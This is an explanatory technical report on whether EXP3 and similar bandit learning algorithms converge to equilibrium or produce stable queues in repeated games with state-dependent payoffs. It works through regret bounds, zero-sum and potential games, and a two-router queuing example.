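# Whether EXP3 and similar bandit learners reach equilibrium or stability in repeated games with state-dependent payoffs

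## What does the question mean, and how does EXP3 work?

EXP3 is a learning rule for a player who repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions and sees only the payoff of the chosen action each time. The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Its guarantees need no assumption about how the payoffs are generated, so game theorists often use it to model a simple, self-interested learner. In many games, however, a player's current action affects the payoffs available later. A router that fails to deliver a packet has to send it again, and an advertiser who wins an auction has less money left for the next one.

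Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems*, analysed a game of this kind. They left open whether some natural form of learning can reach a Nash equilibrium of the long-run version of the game, or at least produce stable outcomes without reaching one. They added, based on simulations rather than a proof, that standard algorithms like EXP3 led to "time-independent, but myopic" behaviour. They suggested that a better outcome may require more powerful algorithms, which weigh current rewards against the long run.

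### A router that resends its packets

A repeated game is a game that the same players play round after round. In the model that Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, introduced earlier the same year, the players are routers, each with a queue of packets, and they share a set of servers. In every round a new packet arrives at router i with probability λ_i. Each router with a packet waiting sends its oldest one to a server of its choice. A server that receives several packets attempts only the oldest of them, succeeds with a fixed probability μ_j, and returns everything it did not serve. The number of packets waiting at a router therefore follows

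Q(t+1) = Q(t) + B(t) − S(t),

where B(t) is 1 if a packet arrived in round t and S(t) is 1 if a server cleared one.

The state of this game is the set of backlogs, which result from past play and affect present payoffs. An action's influence on later rounds is called its carryover effect. Classical results on learning in repeated games leave out this effect. Gaitonde and Tardos (2023) point out in *The Price of Anarchy of Strategic Queuing Systems* that these results assume rounds are independent apart from what the players have learned. That assumption is reasonable for commuters, since Monday's traffic jam is gone by Tuesday morning, but it fails for packets because a delay in one round adds to the congestion of the next.

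The router observes only whether its own packet got through, not how the other servers would have treated it. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machine, once known as a one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of slot machines learns only what the machine they just played paid out.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For a router, this means that no other way of choosing servers would work better, given how the other routers choose. But "better" could refer to the chance of clearing a packet in this round or to the growth of the queue over a million rounds, and in a game with carryover effects, the best strategy by one measure may not be the best by the other.

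### The algorithm

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced EXP3 in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), with packet routing as their motivating example. They argued that a route's costs are unlikely to follow any fixed distribution, so they let an adversary choose the payoffs. There are K actions, and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. The player sets an exploration rate γ between 0 and 1 and starts every action with a weight of 1. Each round t has four steps.

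1. Compute the probability of each action i: p_i(t) = (1 − γ) · w_i(t) / Σ_j w_j(t) + γ/K.
2. Draw an action from these probabilities and observe its payoff x(t).
3. Estimate the payoff of every action. For the action played, the estimate is x(t) divided by the probability with which the player chose it. For all the others it is 0.
4. Multiply the weight of each action by exp(γ · estimate / K).

The γ/K in the first step makes the player try every action occasionally. Without it, the player might stop choosing an action after a few low payoffs, before its payoffs improved. The division in the third step corrects for how rarely the player tries an action. An action with probability p and payoff x gets the estimate x/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the estimate averages to x.

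With two actions, γ = 0.1, and both weights equal to 1, each action has probability 0.5. Suppose the player draws the first action and receives a payoff of 1. The estimated payoff is 1/0.5 = 2, so the action's weight becomes exp(0.1 · 2/2) = exp(0.1), or about 1.105. Its share of the total weight is 1.105/2.105, or about 0.525, and its probability after mixing in exploration is 0.9 · 0.525 + 0.05, or about 0.522. If the payoff had been 0, the weights and probabilities would not have changed. If the action had been at its minimum probability of 0.05, a payoff of 1 would have produced an estimate of 20 and multiplied the weight by e, about 2.72, which is the largest increase the rule allows.

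No backlog, budget or opponent appears anywhere in these steps. The state can affect the learner only through the payoff that it observes.

Auer and colleagues measured performance against the single action that would have paid most over all T rounds. If that action would have paid G in total, the expected shortfall of EXP3 is at most

(e − 1) · γ · G + K ln K / γ.

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. With γ tuned to a known number of rounds T, the bound becomes 2.63 √(TK ln K). For two actions and 10,000 rounds that is about 310, or 0.031 per round; for a million rounds it is about 0.003 per round. With a constant γ, such as the 0.1 above, the first term grows in proportion to G, so the bound no longer guarantees that regret per round vanishes. When T is unknown, Auer and colleagues restart the algorithm with a smaller γ each time the estimated payoffs exceed the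 current guess of how large they will get.

The same paper shows that any algorithm must, for some payoffs, fall short by at least a constant times √(KT). EXP3's guarantee is worse than this by only a logarithmic factor, which a later algorithm by Audibert and Bubeck removed, according to MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024).

### EXP3.P and EXP3-IX

The bound above holds on average over the learner's random draws, and a single run can do much worse. Auer and colleagues calculate that the regret of plain EXP3 might be as large as order T^(3/4), because dividing by a small probability makes the estimates erratic. Their variant EXP3.P adds a bonus to each action's estimate, with larger bonuses for rarely chosen actions, so that the running totals overstate the true payoffs with high probability instead of matching them on average. Its regret is of order √(KT ln(KT/δ)) with probability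 at least 1 − δ, for any δ the user sets. Another version, EXP3.P.1, restarts EXP3.P with a doubled horizon each time, so the user does not have to know T in advance.

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, objected to the forced exploration in these methods. If most actions are poor, a learner that keeps sampling all of them keeps paying for it. EXP3-IX drops the uniform mixing altogether. It works with losses instead of payoffs and divides each observed loss by p + γ instead of p, with a small γ. The estimates then run slightly low, but they cannot explode when p is tiny. With probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

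2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT / ln K) + 1) · ln(2/δ).

In a queue, a bad run leaves a backlog that later rounds have to clear. For this reason, Tardos, in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queueing Systems*, lists a high-probability guarantee, not just an average one, among the requirements of the stability proof. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, likewise assume a learner such as EXP3.P.1. So these stability theorems do not automatically extend to plain EXP3, the algorithm named in the 2020 remark.

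### What external regret compares

The shortfall that these bounds control is external regret. Write u_t(j) for what action j would have paid in round t, and a_t for the action the player took. Then

Regret(T) = max_j Σ_t u_t(j) − Σ_t u_t(a_t).

A learner is no-regret if its regret divided by T tends to zero. When the game has a state, u_t(j) depends on the history of play. Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, evaluate it on the history that actually occurred and call it a "one-step counterfactual". It is the payoff the player would have received from playing j in round t, and each later round is still evaluated on the actual history.

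As an invented example, suppose a router has two identical servers to itself, and each server needs two rounds to clear a packet and rejects whatever arrives in the meantime. The router always uses server A, so every second packet gets in and it earns 0.5 per round. Server B is always idle and would have accepted the packet in any given round, so the comparison puts B's payoff at 1 per round and the router's regret at 0.5 per round. Yet a router that had used B from the start would also have earned 0.5. The router could indeed do better by alternating between the servers, but no fixed choice of server could have earned 1 per round.

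Regret can also make a good strategy look bad. In the two-queue example that accompanied the original question, a router that sometimes uses a slower server has regret when measured round by round, but it does better in the long run.

Tardos gives two formulas. One replaces only the current action and keeps the player's own past. The other replaces the player's whole past with the alternative action, and Tardos suggests, with a question mark, that this may be the comparison one wants. Both hold the other players' moves fixed, whereas policy regret lets the entire history change as it would have if the player had taken the alternative action.

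The EXP3 guarantee still holds in stateful games. Auer and colleagues state that their bounds hold even when an adversary picks each round's payoffs after seeing all of the player's earlier draws, although they leave the reader to check this. Payoffs that depend on a backlog from past choices are one such case. But low external regret may no longer be a sign of playing well in these games.

### Senses of "reaching equilibrium"

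The weakest sense of reaching equilibrium concerns how often each combination of actions has occurred over the rounds played. If the rounds are independent and every player is a no-regret learner, regret per round tends to zero, so in the limit no player could have gained against that record by committing in advance to one fixed action. This condition defines a coarse correlated equilibrium. The frequencies of play therefore approach the set of such equilibria, though the players' strategies may keep changing. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) traces this result to Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) and distinguishes it from last-iterate convergence, in which the strategies currently in use settle down. It also cites Robinson's 1951 result that the frequencies of play can approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

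The argument about averages is weaker when payoffs depend on a state. The regret inequality still holds, but the same combination of actions may give different payoffs when the queues are long than when they are short, so a record of actions alone no longer determines what a player could have earned.

Suppose the strategies do settle, so that every player eventually draws from a fixed distribution in every round. Let v(j) be the average one-round payoff of action j over the states that this play produces. The draw does not depend on the current state, so a player with probabilities p_j earns Σ_j p_j v(j) per round, and regret per round tends to max_j v(j) − Σ_j p_j v(j). This is zero only if every action the player regularly uses has the highest v. Each player is then choosing actions with the highest average one-round payoff, given the states that all the players together create, which is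 a per-round equilibrium. Gaitonde and Tardos use a stricter version in their first paper, where each router sends to a server with the highest chance of success at every time step.

Long-run equilibrium is defined differently. In the "patient" game of Gaitonde and Tardos, each router permanently picks one fixed randomisation over servers. A profile is an equilibrium if no router can lower the long-run growth rate of the age of its oldest packet by picking another randomisation. This definition accounts for all the consequences of a deviation, including its effect on rivals' backlogs. But it covers only fixed randomisations, so a router might still gain from a strategy that reacts to what has happened. Gaitonde and Tardos leave open whether similar results hold for a larger space of strategies.

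The last possibility is that the system is stable even though the strategies never settle. Stability restricts only the backlog, and its definition varies from paper to paper. In the patient game, a system is stable if the age of the oldest packet, divided by the time elapsed, tends to zero for every queue. Abel and colleagues more strictly require the expected number of packets to stay below a constant at all times. Gaitonde and Tardos note that with a single queue and a single server, both with rate 0.5, the expected backlog grows like √t, which is slow enough to meet the first definition but not the second.

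"Myopic" and "time-independent", the two adjectives in the remark about EXP3, describe separate properties. A player is myopic if it ignores the effect of its actions on later rounds. *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* uses the word this way, for players who play an equilibrium every period without regard to the future. A player is time-independent if it uses the same mix in every round. The routers in the patient game are time-independent but not myopic, because they fix their mix once and choose it for its long-run effect. A greedy router that always picks the server most likely to accept its packet is myopic, but it need not be time-independent. Palma Foster and Tardos observe that such a router visits identical buffered servers in turn. A simulation in which the probabilities flatten out is therefore evidence of time-independence, but showing that the resting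 point is myopic also requires comparing it with what a player would earn in the long run by moving away from it.

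## Does EXP3 reach equilibrium when the rounds are independent?

Most theorems about EXP3 in games cover the case without a state, where the players face the same payoffs in every round. In two-player zero-sum games, the long-run frequencies of play approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the general guarantee is much weaker. In both kinds of game, the players' current action probabilities may never settle.

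### Average play in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let M(i, j), a number between 0 and 1, be what the row player earns when it picks i and the column player picks j, and let the column player earn 1 − M(i, j). After T rounds with actions i_t and j_t, the two regrets are

R_row = max_i Σ_t M(i, j_t) − Σ_t M(i_t, j_t)

R_col = Σ_t M(i_t, j_t) − min_j Σ_t M(i_t, j).

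Adding them cancels the payoffs that the players actually earned. Let p and q be the frequencies with which the row player and the column player have used their actions so far. Because M never changes, Σ_t M(i, j_t) equals T · M(i, q), and Σ_t M(i_t, j) equals T · M(p, j). Dividing the sum of the regrets by T therefore gives

max_i M(i, q) − min_j M(p, j) = (R_row + R_col) / T.

The left side is the exploitability gap of the pair (p, q), which is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If both players are no-regret learners, the right side tends to zero, so the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria. The players' average probabilities also approach this set, because they differ from the frequencies only by a sampling error that shrinks over time.

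Neu's bound for EXP3-IX guarantees that, with two actions per player and a million rounds, each player's regret is below 0.0122 per round with probability at least 95%. The gap is then below 0.025 with probability at least 90%. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) reports that Wei and Luo improved this rate to T^(−3/4) under bandit feedback, but only for a specific class of algorithms.

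### Average play in general games

With more than two players, or payoffs that do not sum to a constant, the earned payoffs no longer cancel, and no-regret learning guarantees only that the frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. After any finite number of rounds, the frequencies violate the equilibrium condition by at most the largest regret per round of any player, because that regret is what the player could have gained per round by sticking to one action. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes this argument as apparently folklore.

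The set of coarse correlated equilibria can be much larger than the set of Nash equilibria. In this invented game, two players each choose A, B or C, and the table shows what a player earns for choosing the row's action when the opponent chooses the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

C pays more than A whatever the opponent does, so no Nash equilibrium uses A. With A ruled out, B always pays more than C, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose B. But suppose both choose A in half of the rounds and both choose B in the other half. Each earns 0.8 per round. Always choosing A or always choosing B would have earned 0.4, and always choosing C would have earned 0.6. Neither player therefore has any regret, and their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The same is true if both choose A in any share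 of the rounds up to three quarters and both choose B in the rest.

External regret does not capture the mistake because it only compares the player's results with using one action throughout. A player who had replaced A with C and kept B would have earned 0.9. Internal regret measures the gain from such replacements, and learners that also keep it low approach the smaller set of correlated equilibria. *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2017) cites an even more extreme case from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, a four-action variant of rock-paper-scissors. It has a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players use only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that always give a lower payoff than some alternative.

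EXP3 would not keep choosing A in the invented game. C's payoff is at least 0.2 higher than A's in every round, so C's weight outgrows A's until the player chooses A only through forced exploration. The set of coarse correlated equilibria therefore limits what no-regret learners in general can do, but a particular learner may end up in only a small part of that set.

### Why current strategies may keep moving

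In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the other player wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly.

Suppose both players start by showing heads more than half the time. Heads is then the better action for the matcher and tails for the opponent, so the matcher's probability of heads rises while the opponent's falls. Once the opponent shows mostly tails, the matcher shifts towards tails. When the matcher's probability of heads drops below one half, the opponent shifts back towards heads. The two probabilities circle around the equilibrium, and each one's average over a full circle can be close to one half even if the two are never both near one half at the same time.

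Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that the average motion of exponential weights can cycle like this forever in zero-sum games, as Cohen and colleagues report. Random draws can push the players toward the edges, where some action has zero probability. *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault, 2024) describes a result by Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras for zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action a positive, rational probability. With a constant learning rate, the share of time the players spend in any fixed region away from the edges tends to zero. Those players see the payoff of every action, which is more information than EXP3 uses.

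### How fast current strategies can converge

Other algorithms can make the current strategies converge in zero-sum games, but more slowly than the average strategies do. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on how fast current strategies can converge under uncoupled learning, in which each player's rule uses only that player's own payoffs and observations.

Their proof uses a game with two actions per player. The row player's first action loses with probability 2/3 − ε against the first column and 1/3 + ε against the second. The second action loses with probability 1/3 and 2/3. The column player's only equilibrium strategy is to randomise evenly, whatever the value of ε, while the row player's depends on ε. If the column player chooses the first column with probability 1/2 + δ, the row player's two actions lose with probability

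1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε and 1/2 − δ/3.

The unknown ε appears only multiplied by δ. As the column player approaches equilibrium, δ shrinks and the row player's losses contain less information about ε, and none at δ = 0.

In a rough calculation, each round adds information of order (δε)², and the row player needs a total of about 1 to tell ε from −ε. If δ shrinks like t^(−a), the sum of δ² over T rounds grows like T^(1−2a), so the smallest detectable ε is about T^(−(1−2a)/2). Both players' errors shrink at the same rate when a = (1 − 2a)/2, or a = 1/4. Fiegel and colleagues prove that no uncoupled learner can guarantee a root-mean-square exploitability gap that shrinks faster than t^(−1/4) in all these games. For the mean gap, the limit is t^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes around 10,000 rounds at the rate for averages, t^(−1/2), and around 100 million at t^(−1/4).

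The same paper adapts EXP3-IX to reach the limit, up to logarithmic factors. In round t, with probability t^(−1/2), both players play EXP3-IX and update their weights. Otherwise, both play the average strategy EXP3-IX has produced so far. After a million rounds, about 2,000 have been learning rounds, so the average is accurate to about 1/√2000, which is of order t^(−1/4). The learning rounds have also become rare enough to add an error of the same order.

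The method plays the averages, so its convergence is not evidence that EXP3-IX's own probabilities settle. The players also need to learn in the same rounds, so they share one random number at the start. Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that such players are not uncoupled in the usual sense. Their second algorithm is a version of EXP3 that pulls each player's probabilities towards the uniform distribution. It needs no shared number and no averaging, but the strength of the pull depends on the total number of rounds, and the t^(−1/4) rate holds only near the end.

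*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches the t^(−1/4) rate with high probability, again up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm replaces the penalty behind exponential weights with one that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. Algorithms by Cai and colleagues reached t^(−1/8) in 2023 and t^(−1/5) in 2025. The 2023 work also covered games with a state.

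The exponent 1/4 also appears when the players choose points from convex sets instead of actions from a list. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this rate with high probability. Each player stays close to a running average and estimates the value of other strategies by comparing the average's reward with the rewards of slightly shifted versions of it. Phase n of the algorithm lasts about n³ rounds, so the first n phases take about n⁴ rounds, after which the error is about 1/n. But each player observes the exact payoff of its chosen point, while an EXP3 player would see only the outcome of one random draw. Maiti and colleagues warn that results for the two kinds of feedback are not directly comparable.

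The speed limit no longer applies if the players can see each other's actions. In the game with the unknown ε, the row player could then estimate the losses against each column separately, even if the column player randomises evenly. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) achieves a gap of order √(d/t) for d actions per player, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in either d or t. EXP3 does not use the other player's actions. In experiments on randomly generated games in *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020), algorithms that recorded both players' actions and estimated the whole payoff matrix did better than EXP3.

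### Potential games

Current strategies can also converge in potential games, where the players' interests are aligned through a single function of everyone's actions. When one player alone switches action, this function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Choosing between congested roads is a standard example. A player who switches to improve its own payoff also raises the function, so the players cannot cycle as they do in Matching Pennies.

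Cohen and colleagues analysed a learner that explores and estimates payoffs as EXP3 does, with ε as its exploration rate. Unlike EXP3 with a fixed γ, it gives later observations less influence by multiplying the nth estimate by a step size s_n, proportional to 1/n^β, when it updates the weights.

If ε stays fixed and 0 < β ≤ 1, the players' probabilities converge with probability 1 to an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the error goes to zero as ε does. The theorem covers "generic" potential games, in which small changes to the payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. When the players settle on one action each, apart from exploration, those actions form a strict equilibrium, where any player who switches alone does worse. For β < 1, the players approach it at a rate of exp(−c·n^(1−β)) for some positive c, much faster than one would expect from the regret bound.

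The proof compares the learners with the replicator equation, in which an action's probability grows when its payoff is above the player's average. The common function rises along every path of this equation until the path comes to rest. Some resting points are not equilibria, because an action with probability zero stays at zero even if its payoff would be high. A separate argument about the random draws rules out those points. The comparison requires expected payoffs to depend only on the players' current probabilities. In a queue they also depend on the backlog, so the theorem does not apply directly.

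A second theorem lets exploration vanish and concludes that the players reach an exact Nash equilibrium. It requires β to be above 1/2 and at most 1, and sets three conditions on the exploration rate ε_n:

- s_n/ε_n² tends to zero;
- the sum of s_n²/ε_n is finite;
- (ε_n − ε_(n+1))/s_n² tends to zero.

As printed, the second and third conditions contradict each other. With s_n = n^(−β) and ε_n = n^(−α), the second requires 2β − α > 1 and the third requires 2β − α < 1, and other schedules have the same conflict. The third condition may have been meant to contain s_n instead of s_n², in which case s_n = 1/n and ε_n = n^(−1/4) would satisfy all three. The theorem for fixed exploration does not depend on these conditions and is safer to rely on.

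### Constant learning rates

The step sizes in potential games have to shrink because exponential weights behaves chaotically when its step size is constant and too large. Palaiopanos and colleagues, cited by Cohen and colleagues, found this behavior even in potential games with two players and two actions.

D'Andrea and colleagues studied exponential weights with constant learning rates in general games. After each round, their players see what every action would have earned against the actions the others chose. D'Andrea and colleagues left the extension to EXP3 for future research.

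They proved that the probability of playing a given strict equilibrium in the next round tends to either 0 or 1. They also showed that at any limit of the players' strategies, all the actions a player uses must give the same payoff against every combination of actions that the opponents use. A Nash equilibrium requires only that these payoffs be equal on average. If two of a player's actions gave different payoffs against some combination, the opponents would play that combination infinitely often, and each time the ratio of the two actions' weights would change by a fixed factor, so the probabilities could not settle. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium that meets this condition, so the strategies never converge in that game.

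In strong coordination games, where players earn something only if they all choose the same action, the strategies converge to a strict equilibrium with probability 1. Which equilibrium they reach depends partly on chance. D'Andrea and colleagues simulated a two-player version 500 times from each starting point with a learning rate of 0.1. The players coordinated on the first action in 49% of runs when both started with probability 0.5 of choosing it, and in 84% when both started at 0.6. It is still not known whether the strategies converge in all games where the players share the same payoff.

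A similar argument limits where EXP3 with a fixed γ can converge. EXP3 raises an action's weight whenever that action earns a positive payoff, even if the other actions would have earned just as much. With γ fixed, these increases do not shrink over time. As long as positive payoffs of a certain size keep coming, an action's share of the total weight cannot converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so the probabilities can converge only to a single favourite action plus exploration. If a simulated player seems to settle on any other mixture, the plot must show small fluctuations around a level, an average, or a version of EXP3 whose steps shrink.

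### Can any uncoupled rule always reach a Nash equilibrium?

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled, deterministic learning rule that runs in continuous time and stays fixed throughout can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a unique equilibrium. In their setting, "uncoupled" means that a player's behaviour may not depend on the other players' payoff functions, although the player sees everyone's actions.

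Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, then allowed random moves. They showed that even then, if players remember only the latest round and their rule does not change over time, no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to a pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) in every game that has one. One of their counterexamples is the following game, in which every payoff is 1 or 0 and each cell names the player who earns 1.

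| | Column player picks α | Column player picks β | Column player picks γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player picks α | row player | column player | row player |
| Row player picks β | column player | row player | row player |
| Row player picks γ | column player | column player | both players |

The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ). In every cell, at least one player is already choosing a best response. That player has to stay put, because different payoffs for the opponent could have made the current cell the only pure equilibrium. The player cannot tell that game from this one, and moving would be wrong there. So at most one player can move at a time. If neither is choosing γ, they cannot both switch to it at once. If only one is choosing γ, the other is already choosing a best response and does not move. So players who start anywhere else never reach (γ, γ).

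Remembering one more round removes the obstacle. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, a player repeats its action if everyone did the same thing in the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it picks an action uniformly at random. Once the players happen to play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. Equilibria that require randomisation need more memory. If players recall a fixed number of past rounds, their long-run frequencies can approach an approximate equilibrium in every game, but their round-by-round probabilities cannot. If players can instead choose what to store in a finite memory, the round-by-round probabilities can converge as well.

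These impossibility theorems do not apply to EXP3, because it randomises and its weights carry information from every past round. Unlike EXP3, though, the rules that succeed rely on exhaustive random search and let a player check whether its action was a best response. Hart and Mas-Colell expect that players who see only their own payoffs would have to keep experimenting even at an apparent equilibrium. If the players' rule does not change over time, they could at best achieve some form of convergence in probability, such as being close to equilibrium most of the time.

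## What does EXP3 do in the queueing game where the question was posed?

In the queueing game, two routers can each have no regret while their queues grow forever, even though either router could stop the growth alone. Gaitonde and Tardos showed this in *Virtues of Patience* with a two-server example. Their evidence that EXP3 leads to this outcome is much weaker.

### How packet age links the rounds

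In the game from the start of the report, router i receives packets at rate λ_i, and server j clears the oldest packet it receives with probability μ_j. The servers have no buffers, so they return any packet they do not clear. When a packet is returned, its router cannot tell whether the server failed to clear it or was busy with an older packet from another router. The router also does not see the other routers' backlogs or know the arrival rates or success rates. EXP3 receives a payoff of 1 for a cleared packet and 0 for a returned one.

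Because servers prefer older packets, packet age links the rounds as well as backlog size. A router that has fallen behind holds older packets, so it has priority over other routers at the same server. Gaitonde and Tardos therefore track the age of each router's oldest packet instead of counting packets. This age rises by 1 every round and falls by an average of 1/λ each time the router clears a packet, because packets arrive 1/λ rounds apart on average. If a backlogged router clears c packets per round, the age of its oldest packet changes by an average of 1 − c/λ per round. When c is larger than λ, this change is negative and the router is catching up.

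### Two routers at one fast server

In the example, each router receives a packet with probability 0.51 per round. The fast server always succeeds, and the slow server succeeds with probability 0.49. Together the servers could clear 1.49 packets per round on average, while only 1.02 arrive. If the routers took turns at the fast server, each could clear 0.745 per round. They cannot take one server each, because the router at the slow server would receive 0.51 packets per round and clear at most 0.49.

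Suppose both routers always use the fast server. It clears one packet per round and gives priority to the router that is further behind, so each router clears about half a packet per round. A router that always used the slow server would have cleared 0.49 packets per round. Each router is therefore using the better of its two fixed actions and has no regret.

But 1.02 packets arrive per round and only 1 leaves, so after a million rounds the routers hold about 20,000 packets between them. The age of each router's oldest packet grows by 1 − 0.5/0.51, or about 0.02, per round, so its oldest packet at that point has waited almost 20,000 rounds.

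### One router sometimes uses the slow server

Suppose router A uses the slow server with probability p in each round, while router B always uses the fast one. As long as both routers have a backlog, the fast server clears one packet per round, and the slow server clears an average of 0.49 packets in each round that A uses it. Together the servers clear an average of 1 + 0.49p packets per round, which exceeds 1.02 once p is above about 0.041.

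A also has to keep up with its own arrivals. Even if it won every contest at the fast server, it could clear only (1 − p) + 0.49p = 1 − 0.51p packets per round, which is above 0.51 as long as p is below about 0.96. Gaitonde and Tardos say only that a slight deviation by one router is enough for stability. The two thresholds, like the other results in this table, follow from their formula for long-run growth when every router randomises with fixed probabilities.

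| A's probability of using the slow server | Most that A and B can clear per round | Most that A alone can clear per round | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Both routers' oldest packets age by 0.020 per round |
| 0.02 | 1.010 | 0.990 | Both age by 0.010 per round |
| 0.1 | 1.049 | 0.949 | Both queues are stable |
| 0.5 | 1.245 | 0.745 | Both queues are stable |
| 1 | 1.490 | 0.490 | A's oldest packet ages by 0.039 per round, and B's queue is stable |

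A has a wide range of good choices, but moving completely to the slow server would leave it worse off than staying at the fast one. The example also doesn't require the two options to be almost equally good. In a talk, Tardos used a slow server with a success rate of 0.47 and a router that sends a tenth of its packets there. The routers can then clear 1.047 packets per round, which is still enough.

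### Why the router gains but has regret

A can gain by using a server that is worse in every round, but only because the rounds are not independent. B's strategy never changes, so A's gain does not come from B reciprocating.

Packet age explains this. If p = 0.1 and both routers start with equally old backlogs, B has the fast server to itself in a tenth of the rounds, so it starts to catch up and its oldest packet becomes younger than A's. A then has the older packet more often and wins more of the rounds in which they meet. This continues until both routers clear packets at the same rate, half of 1.049, or 0.5245 per round.

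A clears 0.5245 packets per round, 0.4755 through the fast server and 0.049 through the slow one. It uses the fast server in only 90% of rounds, so its packets now get through there 52.8% of the time, up from 50%. Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet (2021) write in *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems* that a router can benefit from letting others clear their packets because it may gain priority later. Both routers now clear more than the 0.51 packets they receive per round. The age of each router's oldest packet falls by about 0.028 rounds per round, so they could clear the backlog from the first million rounds in roughly 700,000 more.

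External regret doesn't capture this benefit because it is calculated with the history held fixed. In the rounds when A used the slow server, its chance of success was 49%. Given the ages of the packets at the time, its chance at the fast server would have been 52.8%. By this calculation, A would have cleared 0.528 packets per round by always using the fast server, so its regret is about 0.004 per round. But A has that 52.8% chance only because it sometimes uses the slow one. If A had used the fast server in every round, it would have cleared 0.5 packets per round.

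The more A uses the slow server, the further that server's success rate falls below the fast server's. The difference is 0.01 when A never uses the slow server and almost 0.04 at p = 0.1. A learner that follows these rates, as EXP3 does, is therefore pushed back toward the fast server more strongly the more it uses the slow one.

This problem affects every stable outcome in the example if the routers use fixed randomisations, because at least one router must then have regret. In a stable system, each router clears 0.51 packets per round in the long run. It sends at most one packet per round, so at least 51% of its attempts succeed. At least one router must use the slow server, because the fast one cannot clear the combined 1.02 packets per round. The slow server succeeds at most 49% of the time, so that router must succeed more than 51% of the time at the fast server, and therefore has regret.

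When both routers use the fast server, they are in a per-round equilibrium but not a long-run one, because either router could reduce its own queue's growth rate from 0.02 to zero by switching to, say, p = 0.1. That switch would produce a long-run equilibrium, since neither router can do better than a growth rate of zero.

The argument relies on the routers choosing without regard to the backlogs, as they do under EXP3, which has no information about whose packet is older. If the routers had that information, the one with the older packet could use the fast server and the other the slow one. The second router would have lost at the fast server anyway, so it would have no regret, and both queues would be stable.

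### How strong is the evidence about EXP3?

Gaitonde and Tardos mention EXP3's behaviour twice in *Virtues of Patience*. Next to the example, they write that no-regret algorithms like EXP3 "empirically seem to exhibit similar behavior". They also refer back to the example in their remark about time-independent but myopic play. They don't report an exploration rate, number of rounds or number of runs, and they show no plot.

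Their earlier 2020 paper and *Virtues of Patience* later became a single article in the *Journal of the ACM*. According to its abstract, no-regret learning "can exhibit efficiency loss due to myopia", but this is presented as a consequence of the theorems, with no mention of simulations. The theorems concern the worst-case behavior of no-regret learners, so they do not establish where EXP3 in particular ends up.

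The remark is still plausible. The argument above shows that if both routers' probabilities settle and their regret vanishes, the outcome cannot be stable. It leaves open only whether EXP3 settles at all. The resting point also fits the earlier argument that EXP3 with a fixed exploration rate can settle only on one favourite action plus exploration, since the favourite here would be the fast server. Plain EXP3 could not settle on a deliberate 90–10 split between the servers.

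The missing settings could change the result. Suppose both routers run EXP3 with γ = 0.1 and come to favour the fast server as strongly as the rule allows. Because of forced exploration, each still uses the slow server in 5% of rounds. By the growth-rate formula, they can then clear about 1.045 packets per round, so the queues would be stable. Stability requires each router to use the slow server in only about 2.1% of rounds, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.042. In this example, the exploration that increases the regret bound would be enough to prevent the instability.

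When γ is tuned for a million rounds, its best value is about 0.0009, and forced exploration accounts for less than 0.05% of each router's choices. The backlog should then eventually grow steadily, but only after both routers have learned to avoid the slow server almost completely. EXP3 starts with equal weights, and routers that split their packets evenly can clear 1.1175 packets per round, so a short simulation could look stable.

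The regret bound does not guarantee that this happens within a million rounds either. If A alone uses the slow server just often enough for stability, its regret is about 0.0009 per round. EXP3's bound is about 0.003 per round after a million rounds and would fall below 0.0009 only after around 13 million. EXP3 may well learn faster than its bound guarantees, but only a simulation with known settings or a proof about EXP3 itself could show when.

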